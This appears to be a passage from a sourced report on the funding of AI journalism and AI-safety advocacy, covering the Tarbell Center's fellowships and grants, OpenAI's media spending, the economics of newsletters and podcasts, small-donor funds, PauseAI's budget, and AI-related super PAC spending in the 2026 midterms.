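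Applicants take a work test and an interview with Tarbell before they meet any newsroom. The newsroom then interviews only candidates Tarbell has approved. Once a fellow arrives, the newsroom's own editors take over. *AI critics funded AI coverage at top newsrooms* (Tani, 2025), an article on the news site Semafor, reports that people familiar with the arrangements at Bloomberg, NBC News and Vox Media all stressed this last point, although none would discuss it on the record.

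The Tarbell Center says that by September 2025 it had arranged 25 placements and 42 per cent of its full-time alumni had moved into journalism jobs at leading outlets. As with MATS, nobody knows how many would have found such jobs anyway. In a review reproduced in Manifund's *Tarbell Center for AI Journalism*, Mowshowitz was unsure whether people entering the field need fellowships, because he already had more technology reporting than he could use.

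Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, whom several fellows have interviewed, thinks they often ask better questions than their senior colleagues. He wrote that they had read the research and that their articles contained fewer factual errors. He added that by "better" he did not mean that they agreed with him. Hobbhahn can judge whether an article describes his research correctly. But he recommended a $10,000 grant to Tarbell in the same review, and he works in the field that Tarbell's donors want reporters to cover.

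### Who pays, and what they hope to change

By late 2026 Manifund had recorded 17 grants to Tarbell from 11 funders, totalling $25,993,457. Coefficient Giving gave $23.1 million of this, or 89 per cent. Jaan Tallinn gave another 8 per cent, including $807,000 that the Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended in September 2026. The Future of Life Institute gave $150,000, or about 0.6 per cent.

Tarbell has refused money, though not yet from a donor it needs. In September 2026 it returned $28,650 that people had given through Manifund, because Manifund had decided to hire Caroline Ellison, who once ran the trading firm tied to FTX. The sum was about 0.1 per cent of Tarbell's recorded funding. If Tarbell fell out with Coefficient, it would probably have to close most of its programmes.

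In its 2025 appeal to donors, Tarbell argues that newsrooms neglect AI because they are short of money and staff, and because many journalists doubt that transformative AI could arrive within 20 years or endanger society. It attributes much of this doubt to how few journalists have studied the evidence. Tarbell wants reporters to treat AI with at least as much urgency as climate change, and hopes to support 10,000 high-quality stories by 2030.

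Tarbell also says it judges applicants on "journalistic excellence and understanding of AI, not ideological alignment". Both statements can be true, because a good reporter can study the arguments for catastrophic risk and remain unconvinced. But a selector who thinks doubt usually comes from ignorance may mistake an informed sceptic for someone who hasn't done the reading. Tarbell does not say how many sceptics apply or how many it accepts.

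### The dispute over an NBC News story

In autumn 2025 NBC News published a story by its Tarbell fellow about OpenAI's legal demands to nonprofits that had criticised the company. One of those nonprofits was the Future of Life Institute, which had helped fund Tarbell. According to Tani, OpenAI complained privately to NBC about who had paid the reporter, not about the reporting. NBC then quietly added a disclosure to the story.

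The argument soon moved from one article to the whole fellowship. The Washington Examiner's *Tech donors fund media fellowship shaping coverage of their pet issue* accused a network of donors of paying to insert reporters who would amplify the donors' fears. Tani reported in Semafor on 7 December that people who want faster AI development saw the fellows as free labour that tilted coverage towards one ideology. OpenAI declined to comment for Tani's article.

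Crosson replied that "Tarbell never directs coverage, assignments, or angles". He accused OpenAI of trying to discredit independent reporting instead of answering the findings. Naina Bajekal, Coefficient's communications director and a former executive editor of Time, said Coefficient had no involvement in coverage decisions. An executive at one of Tarbell's partner outlets thought OpenAI should have been examining itself instead of looking for a conspiracy.

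OpenAI was right about the disclosure. The institute's gift was a tiny part of Tarbell's income, but readers could not judge whether it mattered until NBC told them about it. But the late disclosure does not make the story wrong, and nothing in Tani's account suggests that OpenAI found a factual error.

Tani credited fellows with real scoops and noted that some of their work had been positive about AI or critical of both OpenAI and Anthropic. He still advised editors to think twice about taking in reporters paid by an organisation with a point of view when public trust in the media is low. Semafor had employed a Tarbell fellow in 2025 but ended the arrangement after several weeks without publishing any of the fellow's work.

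### Do fellows write different stories?

The Washington Examiner based its case on a review of articles by the 2025 fellows. It found that safety and regulation were among their most frequent topics, and that many of their angles were popular with AI safety advocates in the effective altruism movement. Its examples included chatbots that encourage eating disorders, deepfakes, cheating, prejudice in AI models, data security and data centres' energy use.

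Most of those subjects would appeal to any technology reporter, and some have little to do with the catastrophic risks that Tarbell's main donors worry about. The newspaper noted that negative headlines attract more readers, which gives every newsroom a reason to publish them regardless of who pays the reporter. It also found positive stories, such as a report by the fellow at the South China Morning Post that AI had made research at a Chinese company more efficient. A few days later, the same fellow covered a study of the harm that flattering chatbots might do to mental health.

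The review did not compare the fellows' stories with those of their colleagues. If 40 per cent of the fellows' stories concerned AI safety, that would be unusual if their colleagues' share was 10 per cent, but not if it was also 40. To make the comparison, a researcher could take stories about AI from the same outlets over the same months, remove the bylines, and ask readers to record each story's subject, its sources and its treatment of each company. Editors might give fellows the safety stories because the fellows had trained for them, so the researcher would also need to ask who had proposed each story.

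The accusation also changed in September 2026, when *Anthropic allies are behind 'independent' groups ringing AI alarm bells* (Crozier, 2026) linked the funding of such groups to allies of Anthropic. Tarbell has this connection through its donors. Coefficient and Tallinn together supplied 97 per cent of its recorded funding, and both Tallinn and Coefficient's main donor, Moskovitz, invested early in Anthropic.

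If the first accusation is right, donors who fear AI would want harsh coverage of every leading company, including Anthropic; if the second is right, donors protecting an investment in Anthropic would want harsh coverage of only its rivals. The fellows' criticism of Anthropic counts somewhat against the second accusation, but a handful of articles can't settle the question. The same comparison of bylines could settle it if it measured how fellows and their colleagues treated each company.

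Some of the fellowship's influence would be on the amount of AI coverage, which no single article can show. NBC News announced major layoffs in October 2025, a month after its Tarbell fellow started. A newsroom that is cutting staff can keep covering AI if someone else pays for the reporter, while it has no one to cover the local courts or the health service. If a newsroom's only AI reporter writes 100 stories a year and a fellow adds 60, its AI coverage grows by 60 per cent, even if its editors would have approved every one of those stories from a staff reporter.

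### Ten million dollars for newsrooms

In October 2026, Tarbell announced that it would give at least $10 million to newsrooms and other media projects by the end of 2027 (Tani, 2026, *AI nonprofit will spend $10 million on journalism*). That is more than a third of its total recorded funding since 2022. A year earlier, it had planned only a $500,000 pilot for 2026.

The first $480,000 went to *Machine Gods*, a video podcast made with the US public broadcaster NPR by Kevin Roose and Casey Newton, the former hosts of the technology podcast *Hard Fork*. Another $250,000 went to NPR's Power and Influence team to cover AI in politics. Together, the grants make up 7 per cent of the planned total. The deadline for other applicants is 11 December, according to *Tarbell Center offers $10M in grants for AI journalism* (Roush, 2026).

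These grants will usually be between $50,000 and $500,000, whereas Tarbell's earlier reporting grants ranged from $1,000 to $20,000, according to The Media Copilot's *Tarbell Center pledges $10 million for AI journalism by end of 2027* (2026). A freelancer who loses a $5,000 grant may drop one story, but an outlet that has hired four people with $500,000 will have to find their salaries elsewhere or dismiss them when the grant ends. The outlet therefore has a stronger reason to stay on good terms with Tarbell.

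Tarbell has published a list of the subjects it most wants to fund. It includes accountability reporting on the leading AI companies, lobbying and campaign money, AI policy in the United States, Britain and the European Union, incidents involving AI, developments in China, and effects on jobs. It also includes explanatory journalism and AI's potential to transform society. A newsroom could propose a project that fits the list without mentioning extinction, and an enthusiastic series about AI in medicine might qualify. But an outlet that most needs a city hall reporter would have to find an AI angle or seek funding elsewhere.

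Reaction to the plan centred on Tarbell's independence. Tani described Tarbell as close to the AI safety movement, and The Media Copilot asked how it would separate its own interests from the journalism it paid for. Roose replied that Tarbell had not interfered with editorial decisions when Newton previously worked with it through his newsletter, *Platformer*.

Roose and Newton are well placed to notice interference, but the $480,000 award also gives them a reason to speak well of Tarbell. Newton may also have another connection to Tarbell, since Creative Writing News lists him on the independent panel that judges its small reporting grants. Those grants are a separate programme, and there is no sign that he had a say in the award to his own show. Tarbell could remove the doubt by publishing who chose *Machine Gods* and which other projects they considered.

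### OpenAI's money in the media

OpenAI has become the largest corporate supporter of American journalism, according to Tofel's *How to Think About All That Funding from Open AI* (2026). Tofel, who used to run the business side of the investigative newsroom ProPublica, puts the company's cash gifts to US newsrooms at $25 million over the last few years, nearly as much as Tarbell's recorded income from all its donors. OpenAI has given the money through its own fund and two nonprofits, the American Journalism Project and the Lenfest Institute. Tofel discloses that both nonprofits have occasionally been his clients.

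The Lenfest programme has paid for AI engineers rather than reporters. It has placed them in 11 news organisations for two years each, where they build tools such as a chatbot that searches a newspaper's archive. In September 2026 OpenAI promised another $10 million, half in cash and half in credits for its own products (Abu-Fadel, 2026, *OpenAI adds another $10 million to Lenfest AI fellowships*). OpenAI has also renewed its support for the American Journalism Project's AI studio. Lenfest will not fund newsrooms that plan to use AI mainly to replace reporters and writers.

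A newsroom that builds its archive, transcripts and research tools on free OpenAI credits will find it harder to stop using OpenAI's products when the credits run out. Tofel thinks the gifts are partly marketing and may also soften newsrooms' attitudes to regulation and taxes. He points out that OpenAI and several of its rivals are fighting news publishers in court over the use of their articles, and that Facebook funded news generously until it lost interest. He wants newsrooms to disclose the original source of the money as well as any intermediary, and to spend correspondingly more on scrutinising AI companies, but he doesn't tell them to refuse the money.

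The Philadelphia Inquirer, one of the 11 organisations with an engineer from the Lenfest programme, published a long article in April 2026 about the movement warning of AI's dangers. The Washington Examiner's reasoning would be a weak basis for calling that article OpenAI-funded journalism, because the engineer builds software and nothing suggests that OpenAI had any part in the article. Critics of Tarbell have a somewhat stronger case because its money pays the people who write the stories, but the critics still need evidence from the stories themselves.

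Tofel worries less about the people who will soon be giving away AI fortunes, because there will be many of them with different motives. Tarbell does not yet have that range of donors and gets nearly 90% of its money from one grantmaker.

OpenAI went further in 2026 and bought a media company, TBPN, whose daily online talk show interviews technology leaders. The show had around 70,000 viewers an episode across several platforms and about $5 million in advertising revenue in 2025, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI decides the best way to fight critical AI coverage*. OpenAI promised that the hosts would keep control of their programming and guests. But the show will stop selling advertising, and it will help with OpenAI's marketing and report to OpenAI's head of communications.

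The Decoder argues that these promises contradict each other, and it is right about how the deal is structured. The hosts may well continue to ask hard questions, but OpenAI now pays their salaries and can replace them. OpenAI also closed the advertising business, whose income would have let them survive a disagreement with their owner.

### What a firewall covers

An editorial firewall is a rule that funders have no say over what a newsroom or journalist publishes. Crosson says Tarbell has two firewalls, one between its donors and its own work, and another between Tarbell and the newsrooms it supports. Tarbell also names everyone who gives it more than $10,000 and asks partner newsrooms to disclose its support.

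Many nonprofit newsrooms in the United States use a standard from the Institute for Nonprofit News. Retraction Watch's *Our Editorial Independence Policy* quotes the part that denies donors any right to review or influence articles. The standard also lets a newsroom accept money to cover a particular topic if it keeps editorial control, as JJIE's *Editorial Independence* shows. A donor can therefore pay for ten stories about AI under the standard, as long as the donor does not try to influence their content.

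Filter acknowledges in its *Editorial Independence Policy* that a restricted grant may affect which areas the magazine covers, though not the viewpoint of its articles, and promises to label every article that such a grant pays for. Under the Center for Public Integrity's stricter *Gift Acceptance Policy*, the newsroom sets its priorities before looking for money to pursue them, and it takes no assignments or commissions from funders.

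The table compares Tarbell's and OpenAI's arrangements by who makes each decision.

| Arrangement | Who chooses the recipient | Who chooses the subject | Who controls the content |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tarbell fellowship | Tarbell approves candidates, then the newsroom chooses among them | Tarbell limits the job to AI; the newsroom directs the reporting | The newsroom's editors |
| Tarbell's newsroom grants | Tarbell | The newsroom proposes a project, guided by Tarbell's priorities | The newsroom |
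| OpenAI's money through Lenfest | Lenfest chooses the newsrooms | The money pays for AI tools, not coverage | The newsroom |
| TBPN | OpenAI bought the show | The show's hosts | The hosts, who report to OpenAI's communications chief |

Evidence from the fellows' editors and Roose suggests that Tarbell's firewalls protect the last column well, but the firewalls do much less in the first two. Coefficient chooses to fund Tarbell, Tarbell trains the candidates and decides which ones a newsroom may meet, and the job exists only because someone wanted more coverage of AI. By the time an editor assigns the first story, other people have decided who will write it and roughly what it will be about. The earlier studies of foundations and social movements found influence at a similar stage, when donors decided which groups to support.

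A firewall also does not remove the pressure to please a donor who may renew a grant. Tarbell faces that pressure first. A large broadcaster would feel little of it because it can manage without a fellow, but a small outlet that depends on a Tarbell grant would feel much more.

Another fellowship shows how a funder's view can shape the choice of subjects. The Pulitzer Center's *As Big Tech's Warnings Make Headlines, Meet the New AI Accountability Fellows* introduces nine journalists from five continents, who can each receive up to $25,000 to investigate data centres and other infrastructure, governments' use of AI, and surveillance. The Center accuses large technology companies of capturing the media through grants and spreading "extinction narratives". Reporters would probably apply to the fellowship closer to their own views, which would be Tarbell for those who think AI might escape human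 control and the Pulitzer Center for those who think that fear is a distraction. Both funders could therefore get the kind of journalism they had hoped for without interfering in the reporters' work.

Public broadcasters in the United States have also tried to guard against the appearance of influence. Under PBS guidelines, according to the journalism review CJR, producers should "even avoid the public perception that program funders have influenced professional judgments". The New York station WNET returned a gift from the Arnold Foundation less than three months after the series it funded began, because viewers might think the foundation's interests had affected the reporting. CJR calls such cases rare. That may mean few funders interfere, or that few stations will return money they have already started to spend.

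NBC chose disclosure, which costs much less than returning a gift and keeps the reporter in work. But its notice appeared on a story that named one of Tarbell's smaller donors. Coefficient, which supplies most of the money, has views about AI policy, so readers might reasonably want to know about its funding whenever a fellow writes about regulating AI. Tofel advises newsrooms that take OpenAI's money to name the original donor as well as the organisation that passed the money on. Applying the same advice to Tarbell's money would solve this problem.

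Editors could also copy the Center for Public Integrity by choosing the subject and the reporter before asking anyone to pay. A newsroom that wanted an AI correspondent would advertise the job itself, hire whoever it thought best, and then apply for a grant to cover the salary. Tarbell's new grants make this possible because they can pay for whole reporting teams. Tarbell would still decide which newsrooms got the money, but it would no longer decide which reporters they could meet.

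## Subscribers, advertisers and small donors

Audiences can also fund coverage of AI, directly through subscriptions and donations or indirectly by watching advertisements. This income does not require a grantmaker's approval, but some of the best-known communicators on AI risk still rely on donors.

### How large an audience has to be

One creator of AI safety videos reported earning about $7 per 1,000 views from YouTube's advertisements on a 40-minute video and $4 on a 10-minute one. Longer videos earn more because YouTube can fit more advertisements into them. Abramovitch put the cost of AI in Context's first film at $126,000. At $4 to $7 per 1,000 views, the film would have needed between 18 million and 31.5 million views to cover that cost from advertising alone. It reached 200 times as many people as its makers had hoped, but its 10 million views would have earned only $40,000 to $70,000.

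By one estimate, sponsors usually pay creators roughly $30 to $70 per 1,000 views, five to ten times what YouTube pays. Subscriptions need a much smaller audience than sponsorship to bring in the same income. The table assumes that readers pay $100 a year and that the newsletter platform Substack keeps its usual 10 per cent.

| Source of income | What it pays | Needed to cover $126,000 |
|---|---|---|
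| YouTube advertising | $4–7 per 1,000 views | 18–31.5 million views |
| Sponsorship | $30–70 per 1,000 views | 1.8–4.2 million views |
| Subscriptions | $90 a reader after fees | 1,400 paying readers |

Sponsorship favors established channels over new ones. At the rates in the sponsorship row, a sponsor who based a fee on the AI in Context team's own forecast of 15,000 to 50,000 views would have paid between $450 and $3,500. A new channel therefore needs a donor, or someone's savings, until it has a record that sponsors can use to set a fee.

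Subscribers also leave. Scott Alexander wrote in a post about his 2023 subscription drive that his blog, Astral Codex Ten, was losing about 10 per cent of its paying readers a year, although he still described his income as embarrassingly large. At that rate, a writer with 5,000 paying readers who recruited no new ones would have about 2,950 after five years. Alexander decided to ask for subscriptions once a year instead of waiting until he needed the money.

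### Who pays for five outlets

The podcast *Cognitive Revolution*, hosted by Nathan Labenz, earns its money from sponsors and YouTube. Chen and Abramovitch put its revenue over two years at $500,000 and its costs at $750,000. About $500,000 of the cost was cash, split evenly between production and Labenz's pay. Abramovitch added the other $250,000 because he thought Labenz's time was worth more than he was paid for it. In cash terms, the podcast roughly broke even while paying its host about $125,000 a year.

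Robert Miles has a page on Patreon, a site where viewers regularly pay creators, but the same analysis gives no figure for it. His grants of about $300,000 cover less than a third of the $1 million that Abramovitch estimated for ten years of work. Some mix of viewers' contributions, advertising and unpaid time made up the difference, and without the Patreon figure nobody can say how independent of grantmakers Miles is.

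Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter, *Don't Worry About the Vase*, comes out about five times a week and is mostly about AI. Everything in it is free, and Mowshowitz asks people to buy a subscription only if they want to give him money and can afford to. He does not publish his subscriber numbers or income. Reletter, a newsletter directory, listed "hundreds" of paid subscribers in June 2026. Even 999 subscribers paying $100 a year would bring in less than $90,000 after Substack's fee. He also charges consulting clients $1,000 an hour, and they can use the time to commission a post.

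Most of Mowshowitz's financial security comes from donors he does not name. In *The Big Nonprofits Post 2025*, Mowshowitz (2025) writes that the blog exists because they gave him generous and "essentially unconditional" support to be a public intellectual. He says they offer their opinions when they talk to him but never try to influence his decisions. Readers cannot verify this. If one of the donors held a large stake in an AI company, readers could not take that into account when reading his reviews of the company's models. Tarbell's rule of naming everyone who gives more than $10,000 would fix this, though some donors might then stop giving.

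Transformer, the newsletter that Tarbell publishes, does not rely on its subscribers for funding. Its main funder is Coefficient, according to Transformer. Its editor, Shakeel Hashim, launched it in 2024 as a weekly newsletter that he mostly wrote alone, and it became a staffed newsroom in September 2025. It had just over 11,000 subscribers in April 2026 and wanted more than 20,000 by the end of the year, according to its job advertisement *We're hiring a Head of Audience*, which also mentions paying for LinkedIn advertisements to find readers.

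Transformer would still need donors if it reached that target. Tangle, a US politics newsletter, is a successful subscription business. Press Gazette reports that 71,000 of the 470,000 people who get Tangle's daily edition pay, and that subscriptions supply about 85 per cent of its $4.15 million in annual revenue, which works out to about $50 per paying reader. If Transformer had 20,000 subscribers and the same share of them paid the same amount, it would earn about $150,000 a year from subscriptions. The advertised job alone paid up to $128,000 in the United States, and Transformer lists six people on its team.

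A single writer has much lower costs. Timothy B. Lee has written *Understanding AI* full time since March 2023 with no outside donors or investors. Lee reported in *Disclosure Statement* that the newsletter had supplied more than 90 per cent of his income since the start of 2024, and that he expected it to be his only income in 2026. Readers can evidently support careful writing about AI, but *Understanding AI* covers the technology in general, so it probably has a wider market than a publication about preventing catastrophe.

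### Sponsors that sell AI

According to its listing by Moment of Zen, *Cognitive Revolution* interviews "the builders on the edge of AI". Companies that sell AI products are natural sponsors because the show's listeners are likely to buy them. The host could therefore be selling advertisements to the same companies whose engineers appear on the show. Chen and Abramovitch do not name the sponsors or say how much of the $500,000 came from AI businesses, so their figures do not show how much the podcast depends on the industry it covers.

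Other technology writers accept the same kind of money. An April 2026 issue of Casey Newton's newsletter, Platformer, included a paid message for Rovo, an AI product made by the software company Atlassian. In an earlier annual review, which Nieman Lab carried, Newton had praised the newsletter for having no advertisements. He labelled the Rovo message as sponsored and opened his column by disclosing that his fiancé works at Anthropic.

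Simon Willison, a software developer who blogs about AI, goes further by listing his sources of income and the companies that sponsor him, and he takes no payment for writing about particular subjects. Readers can use the list to check whether he is gentler with his sponsors than with their competitors. Nobody seems to have made that comparison for any of these outlets.

Transformer avoids the problem by refusing advertising and sponsorship. Its *Editorial standards and ethics* also bars staff from owning shares in companies they cover or in funds that specialise in AI. Transformer can afford these strict rules because Coefficient provides most of its funding. It discloses the relationship when it reports on a funder, so readers at least know about the conflict of interest it has accepted to avoid the others.

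### What paying readers reward

Mowshowitz thinks that applying for grants damages people's work, because writers who must keep justifying themselves to funders choose projects that are easy to explain and avoid ambitious ones. Henry Farrell, a political scientist, makes a similar complaint about relying on subscribers in Programmable Mutter's *Why this is not a paid newsletter*. He argues that writers who need subscribers are pulled towards common obsessions on common topics, while he can publish 4,000 words on whatever interests him.

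Both men can write freely because their money comes with few conditions, Mowshowitz's from donors and Farrell's from a university salary. Very few writers have either. Farrell also has no paying readers to lose, so his argument is a reasonable prediction about other people's behaviour, not a report of his own. He mentions his research with the statistician Cosma Shalizi, which suggests that search engines and social media make even conspiracy theories more alike. That research concerns how people find material online, and applies less well to readers who have already chosen a writer and get the posts by email.

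Newton has felt the pressure to publish often. He describes receiving an excellent tip and feeling something close to dread, because checking it would take phone calls and meetings that a daily newsletter left no time for. As a result, for years he mostly wrote analysis of other people's reporting. In April 2026 he stopped promising paying readers a fixed number of columns and began experimenting with a weekly reporter's notebook, plus other stories when he has something to report.

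When he took an earlier step in this direction, his readers supported it and told him they paid for quality rather than quantity, so the schedule was based partly on his own guess about what they wanted. Willison (2025) avoided the problem by giving away all his posts and charging $10 a month for a short digest of the best ones.

Newton had another reason to change. He thinks AI systems already find interesting links about as well as he does, and will soon compete with his analysis too. If he is right, it will be harder to charge for newsletters that summarise the week's AI news. Mowshowitz's long weekly roundup is an obvious example, but his donors protect him from a fall in demand.

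There is less evidence that subscribers reward alarm. In his review, Newton called paid newsletters "still a hits business" because most of his new subscribers arrived around a few big stories. For a newsletter about AI risk, the big stories will often be frightening. But scoops also attract subscribers, and Newton writes for executives, policy professionals and communications staff, who need accurate information for their jobs. Spartz's success in replacing "blackmail" with "murder" in a video title is clearer evidence that alarm attracts an audience, but the video was free, so viewers only had to decide whether to click.

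Readers who already agree with a writer may also expect to go on agreeing. Someone who subscribes because they fear AI might cancel after a series of posts arguing that a danger was exaggerated, and a writer with 1,400 subscribers would notice losing 100 of them. This is not inevitable, since Tangle became a $4 million business by presenting arguments from across the political spectrum. But American politics has two large camps and many people tired of both, and it is unclear whether enough people want to pay for the best arguments on each side of a debate about AI catastrophe.

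Audience income can also replace grants, if grantmakers give less to writers who have subscribers. In Aceso Under Glass' *Please support this blog (with money)* (2024), a blogger whose biggest funder had closed describes asking two grantmakers about this. Both thought the most likely reduction was zero, and one thought it might be 20 to 30 per cent in an extreme case, which would still leave a writer with $10,000 from readers at least $7,000 better off. The blogger expected larger reductions for a blog earning around $200,000 a year, which seems fair, because a grantmaker should prefer to fund someone who needs the money.

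### Where small donors can give

The Emerging Challenges Fund pooled small gifts for work on AI, engineered pathogens and nuclear weapons. It received $1.5 million from 2,171 people in 2025 up to 19 November, according to Longview Philanthropy's *Join 2000+ people donating through the ECF* (2025). That averages about $690 each. Its six grants in 2025 went to groups working on policy and research, so its donors were not paying for public communication.

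Longview is now closing the fund. Longview Philanthropy's *Emerging Challenges Fund* explains that a public fund covering several causes takes sustained attention, and that Longview's strength is advising major donors. The final grant round includes only gifts that arrived by 30 September 2026. The decision makes financial sense because two clients at Longview's $1 million minimum would give more in a year than all 2,171 people did. Longview directs small donors to the Risks and Resilience Fund at Giving What We Can, which encourages people to donate part of their income, but says it has not evaluated that fund in depth. The Risks and Resilience Fund had sent some of its money to the Emerging Challenges Fund.

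Small donors also lose some access to information about how funds spend their money. Longview Philanthropy published an annual report on the Emerging Challenges Fund, but it sends reports on its private funds only to their donors, who give more than $100,000. Longview says the privacy lets it back riskier or confidential projects. Lightcone Commons asks donors to consider giving at least $50,000 in a round. The Transformative AI Fund accepts small gifts, but by 1 November it had not published any of its grants.

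Applicants post a plan and a budget on Manifund's website, where anyone can read the proposal and donate. Donors' comments and payments appear on the same page. According to Manifund, about 167 projects received $7.05 million this way between 1 January and 1 November 2026, an average of about $42,000.

Most of that money probably did not come from small donors. The AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund alone granted $2.77 million through Manifund in the same period, 39 per cent of the total, and regrantors there also spend other people's money. A related site, grantmaking.ai, gave $1 million to 33 of 581 applicants, but one donor, Anton Makiievskyi, supplied all of it. Small donors can use the public pages to see who else has given and sometimes why. They can also see when a project struggles to raise money, as Singh's plan to pay small video creators did.

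Popular writers can also steer small gifts. *Giving Tuesday* (Mowshowitz, 2026), posted on 1 December 2026, is mostly about an appeal for $650,000 by Balsa Research, a group Mowshowitz founded that works on US shipping law and other policies unrelated to AI. He then discusses Lightcone Commons, whose evaluators, including him, receive a percentage of the money they direct. Readers deciding whether to follow his advice should know about both connections.

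He advises small donors to rely less on people like him. He argues that large funders have usually already paid for the projects that look good on paper, so a donor who doesn't know the people involved is likely to pick from the ones that experts rejected. Small donors do better when they know something the large funders don't, such as how good a friend's work is. Someone who has read an obscure newsletter for three years, for example, can judge better than Coefficient whether its author deserves $500.

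## Grassroots groups and election spending

Small donors matter most to groups that organise protests and lobby politicians, because few large funders will pay for either. By contrast, AI executives, investors and staff gave tens of millions of dollars in 2026 to election campaigns on both sides of the argument over regulation.

### How tax law steers donors

US tax law makes political work more expensive for donors to fund than research or teaching. For a donor who saves 35 cents in tax on every dollar given to charity, a $100,000 gift to a 501(c)(3) group costs $65,000, while the same gift to a 501(c)(4) group or a super PAC costs the full $100,000. A super PAC is a political committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections, as long as it gives nothing to candidates and does not coordinate its spending with them.

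Much of the new AI wealth can't go to campaigns. Donor-advised funds can pay only for charitable work, so Anthropic employees who put shares into one cannot later send the money to a super PAC. Private foundations face a tax penalty if they earmark grants for lobbying. A 501(c)(3) group may lobby a little. Under a formula that many charities choose, a group that spends $500,000 a year can spend at most $100,000 of it on lobbying, including no more than $25,000 on urging the public to contact lawmakers.

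None of these rules stops a charity from organising a march, yet protest groups are among the poorest in AI safety. Donors' caution probably explains this more than tax law does.

### What PauseAI runs on

PauseAI campaigns for an international treaty to pause the development of the most powerful AI systems. It is a federation of national groups, with a central body, PauseAI Global, that gives new chapters their initial funding. The organisation says it has spent about $600,000 since 2023 on work in more than 15 countries. In 2026 it warned that its money would run out in October.

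The British chapter costs about £100,000 a year, according to *One year of PauseAI UK*. PauseAI Global paid for everything until the middle of 2026, when the chapter had to find its own donors. Less than a month before that funding ended, the chapter had raised about £5,000 from individuals.

In its first year the chapter ran two conferences and co-organised a London march of about 300 people, which it calls the largest protest ever held solely about AI risks. More than 60 British politicians signed its open letter accusing Google DeepMind of breaking its safety commitments. A couple of months later, Google gave the UK AI Security Institute early access to its next major model, which it had not done for the previous one. The letter may have helped, but Time magazine had also reported the lapse, and Google may have planned the change anyway.

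Holly Elmore runs PauseAI US, which is a separate organisation partly because it lobbies and has to follow American rules. PauseAI US says it raised $100,000 in one online appeal, more than a third of what it needed for 2025, which implies a budget of under $300,000. It has since counted 194 meetings with lawmakers and more than 5,000 calls and emails from supporters, but those totals do not show how many lawmakers changed their minds.

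Elmore, in *Please vote for PauseAI US in the Donation Election*, wrote that Open Philanthropy "will not fund us for political reasons" and that PauseAI US had no big funders. This is only the applicant's account. The group found a larger donor in May 2026, when the Future of Life Institute's *PauseAI US* (2026) announced a recommended grant of $200,000. That would cover at least eight months at the 2025 budget, but the institute said it might spend 40 times as much on its Protect What's Human advertisements.

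### The case for funding protest

*AI safety grassroots work needs funding and volunteers* (Gates, 2026) argues that grassroots campaigning may be the most underfunded part of AI safety, given its urgency. Vael Gates and an anonymous co-author published this roundup of grassroots groups on 25 November. The groups wrote most of their own entries, and nobody independently checked their claims. Gates also founded a grassroots group, Humans in Control, and so knows the problem first-hand and sympathises with the groups seeking funding.

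Gates thinks there is little time left to slow AI down, and that groups need money within weeks rather than months. People who doubt their group can pay next month's salaries tend to plan small, cautious campaigns. Donors may then conclude from the modest results that the group was never worth much money.

PauseAI's spending since 2023 equals only about 0.03 per cent of what the thirteen funders in Manifund's bulletin expected to give in 2026. A low budget shows that donors have neglected a group, but not that more money would make it effective. PauseAI UK says attendance at its protests has very roughly doubled every seven months. A funded chapter growing much faster than a similar unfunded one would be better evidence that money helps.

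Some people in the field fear that a mass movement could, for example, make AI a partisan issue or turn against harmless uses of the technology. Grace (2026), in *Live disagreements with people around me*, says that some of them treat the public as a "wild and crazy god" that nobody should wake. Grace thinks the dangers of a movement are small compared with failing to stop dangerous AI. Funders may also worry about their reputations, and the company that runs the Survival and Flourishing Fund's grant rounds refuses work it considers inflammatory.

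Like Elmore, Williams (2026), in *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It*, blames effective altruism's closeness to AI companies. The funding of PauseAI US is consistent with this view. The Future of Life Institute, which refuses money from AI developers, supports the group, while Coefficient, which has friends among Anthropic's executives, apparently does not. But a funder that only wanted to avoid political controversy would also decline to support it. In the midterms, some people at AI companies also paid for campaigns to regulate their own employers.

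### Who paid for the midterm campaigns

Leading the Future, the largest pro-industry network, began in August 2025 with more than $100 million. *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) reports that the money came from the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, the investor Ron Conway and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. By April the network said it had raised more than $140 million, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026). It favors light regulation and a single national law that would override state laws, and it has separate arms to support Democrats and Republicans.

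Leading the Future then reported no new donations between July and September. Brockman withdrew a planned second donation of $25 million after OpenAI staff objected, and Conway came to regret giving, according to a member of his staff. Hashim and Irwin say that reporting by their newsletter, Transformer, which Coefficient funds, helped provoke the objections at OpenAI.

The main network on the other side is Public First. It is centred on a 501(c)(4) nonprofit, Public First Action, which has three linked political committees, one for each party and one for both. Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026) reported in June that Anthropic had given $20 million of the $80 million the group said it had raised. The nonprofit does not have to name its other donors (The Texas Tribune, 2026), so voters could not find out who had given most of the money. Anthropic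 has since doubled its contribution to $40 million.

According to *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026), Anthropic barred the nonprofit from spending the company's gift on elections. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave the network $1 million of his own money. The restriction probably has less effect than it seems to, because if Anthropic pays for the nonprofit's staff and policy work, the nonprofit can spend more of its other donors' money on candidates.

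Several smaller committees joined in. Guardrails Alliance raised money from AI workers and teachers' unions, and a veteran of Kamala Harris's 2024 presidential campaign helped lead Tomorrow Together. Gage (2026), in *The AI factions*, calls both groups populist because they object mainly to who controls AI, not to the technology itself. Most totals still include them on the safety side.

In the Axios article *AI safety money floods into political races*, Curi (2026) reported that safety groups and individual donors, including researchers at OpenAI and Redwood Research, had spent $48 million by mid-October. Curi does not say who prepared the analysis behind this total, which seems to mix money spent with money raised. It includes Guardrails Alliance, for which Curi gives only the $11.7 million it had raised. That same week, Hashim and Irwin put the group's spending against Leading the Future's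 candidates at $1.2 million.

Other counts use different definitions. *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) cites a tracker that covers both sides.

| Count | What it covers | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Curi, 14 October | Safety groups and individual donors | $48M |
| Hashim and Irwin, 16 October | Leading the Future and its affiliates | $28.4M |
| Sledge, 29 October | Both main networks, primaries only | $50.7M |
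| Stan, 5 November | AI super PACs in 68 House and Senate races | $79M |
| Gage, 6 November | Pro-industry super PACs | $27.9M |
| Gage, 6 November | Safety and populist super PACs | $44.4M |

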